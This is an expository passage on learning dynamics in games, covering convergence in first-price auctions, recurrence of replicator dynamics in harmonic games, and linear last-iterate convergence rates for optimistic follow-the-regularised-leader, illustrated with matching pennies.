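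Learning in auctions may also succeed for reasons other than high potentialness. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener, 2026) proves convergence in first-price auctions with private valuations without using a potential. It shows that the largest difference, over all valuations, between the current bid and the equilibrium bid always shrinks. For two bidders with uniformly distributed valuations, this difference shrinks like $e^{-t}$ in continuous time. The proof requires all bidders to share one bidding strategy and update it together, so it does not cover independent learners. It also does not cover all-pay contests.

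### Learning in harmonic games

In a purely harmonic game, the gains from all single-player deviations add up to zero at every joint action. At a pure equilibrium none of these gains is positive, so all are zero, and every player is indifferent between all their actions. Harmonic games therefore almost never have a pure equilibrium. They always have a mixed equilibrium in which every player chooses uniformly at random.

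The replicator equation cannot approach this uniform equilibrium from any other start. Let player $i$ have $m_i$ actions. Averaging the condition on gains over a joint strategy $x$ gives, by multilinearity,

$$\sum_i m_i\,\big[u_i(\text{uniform}, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big] = 0.$$

The bracketed expression is what player $i$ would gain by switching alone to the uniform mixture. Under the replicator equation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform mixture and player $i$'s strategy falls at this rate. The sum of the players' divergences, weighted by $m_i$, therefore stays constant. In a potential game, the same equation makes Φ rise until the strategies settle.

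Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski proved in 2024 that this motion is recurrent in harmonic games, meaning that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* and study what happens when play proceeds in rounds. Their broader definition of harmonic games lets deviations have different positive weights and includes every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

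Follow-the-regularised-leader overshoots the closed orbits it follows in continuous time when it is run in discrete steps. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in harmonic games where each player's payoff is a sum over two-player interactions, play moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate as long as it stays within a fixed distance of the equilibrium.

Optimistic versions of the rule correct for the overshooting by predicting the next utility vector, usually by counting the latest one twice. Legacci and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that their current strategies approach the set of equilibria in harmonic games, but without a rate. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the game and with a small enough constant step η, the strategies converge to a single equilibrium, and their divergence from it after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times

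$$e^{-\gamma\eta^2 t},$$

where γ > 0 depends on the game. This is a linear rate in the terminology of optimisation, since the bound shrinks by a fixed factor each round. If there are several equilibria, the starting point determines which one the players reach.

In matching pennies, the prediction determines whether play near the equilibrium moves away from it or toward it. Each round of multiplicative weights multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about $1 + \eta^2/2$, while each round of the optimistic version multiplies it by about $1 - \eta^2/2$. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in roughly 140 rounds under the ordinary rule and halves in about the same number under the optimistic one.
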